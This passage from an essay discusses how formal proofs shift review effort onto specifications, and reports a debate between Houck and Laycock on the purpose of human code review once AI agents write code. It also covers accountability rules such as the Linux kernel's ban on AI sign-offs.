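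The classification of finite simple groups takes more checking. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. A reader has to check the definitions of all the families and exceptions. If someone defined one family so broadly that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would become trivial, and the checker would accept a short proof of it. Reading the definitions is still far less work than following the proof.

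Software has the same problem. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof assumes that the computer runs the program as the specification language describes.

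Most software has no agreed specification as precise as a theorem. In the Django experiment, many of the patches counted as wrong may have failed only because a test required more than the problem description did. A proof could not have settled those cases until somebody decided what the software should do. Formal proof moves the reviewer's effort from the code to the specification, which saves the most work when the specification is much shorter than the code and changes less often.

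### Laycock and Houck on what review is for

If machines can find many of the defects, the remaining case for human review depends on what else it provides. Houck and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed about this on a panel and then in print.

Houck argues that review has spread knowledge, taught junior engineers and given teams a sense of joint ownership. He wants AI to handle the routine parts so that people can concentrate on judgement. He doesn't want people to spend more hours reviewing, and cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on it. He praises RADAR's selectiveness but repeats its developers' warning that people may learn less from one another as automated review expands.

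Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, agrees that those benefits matter but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to get them. She proposes that engineers compare designs before anyone builds one, work in pairs to learn from each other, and turn important design rules into automatic checks. People would then review only exceptional changes, such as those that affect security, could do widespread damage or leave the team unsure.

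Laycock's argument is strongest on timing. A reviewer who first sees a design when the code is complete has little influence over it, and rejecting it wastes the work. But when an agent writes the code after the meeting, the people who designed it don't know whether the agent built what they asked for. Laycock partly grants this, since she would still consider reviewing a major architectural change to confirm that the agreed design "was implemented right".

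Bacchelli and Bird's interviews support Houck's claim that people learn from review, but they don't show that people learn more from it than from pairing. Neither writer cites a comparison of teams that moved their discussions earlier with teams that kept compulsory review. Such a comparison would need to measure understanding directly, for instance by asking engineers to predict how their system would behave after a change. Design sessions are easier to skip than compulsory approval, although people can approve a change without reading it. The comparison would therefore also need to run long enough to show whether teams kept holding the sessions when deadlines were close.

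Laycock writes that engineers need "to understand systems, not diffs". Tests, rollbacks and proofs don't give them that understanding. A team can know that its software meets a specification and still be unable to explain why the specification is right, or to decide what to change when customers want something new.

Machine checks also can't be held responsible for the result. *Vibe Coding* notes that the Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI if they label the work, but forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person adds to vouch for a contribution. At Meta, an engineer whose change skips human review must belong to a team with an on-call rota, so there is someone to contact if the change fails. Being responsible gives people a reason to check but doesn't ensure that they do. LoDuca was responsible for the filing in *Mata v. Avianca* but did not look up the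 cases.
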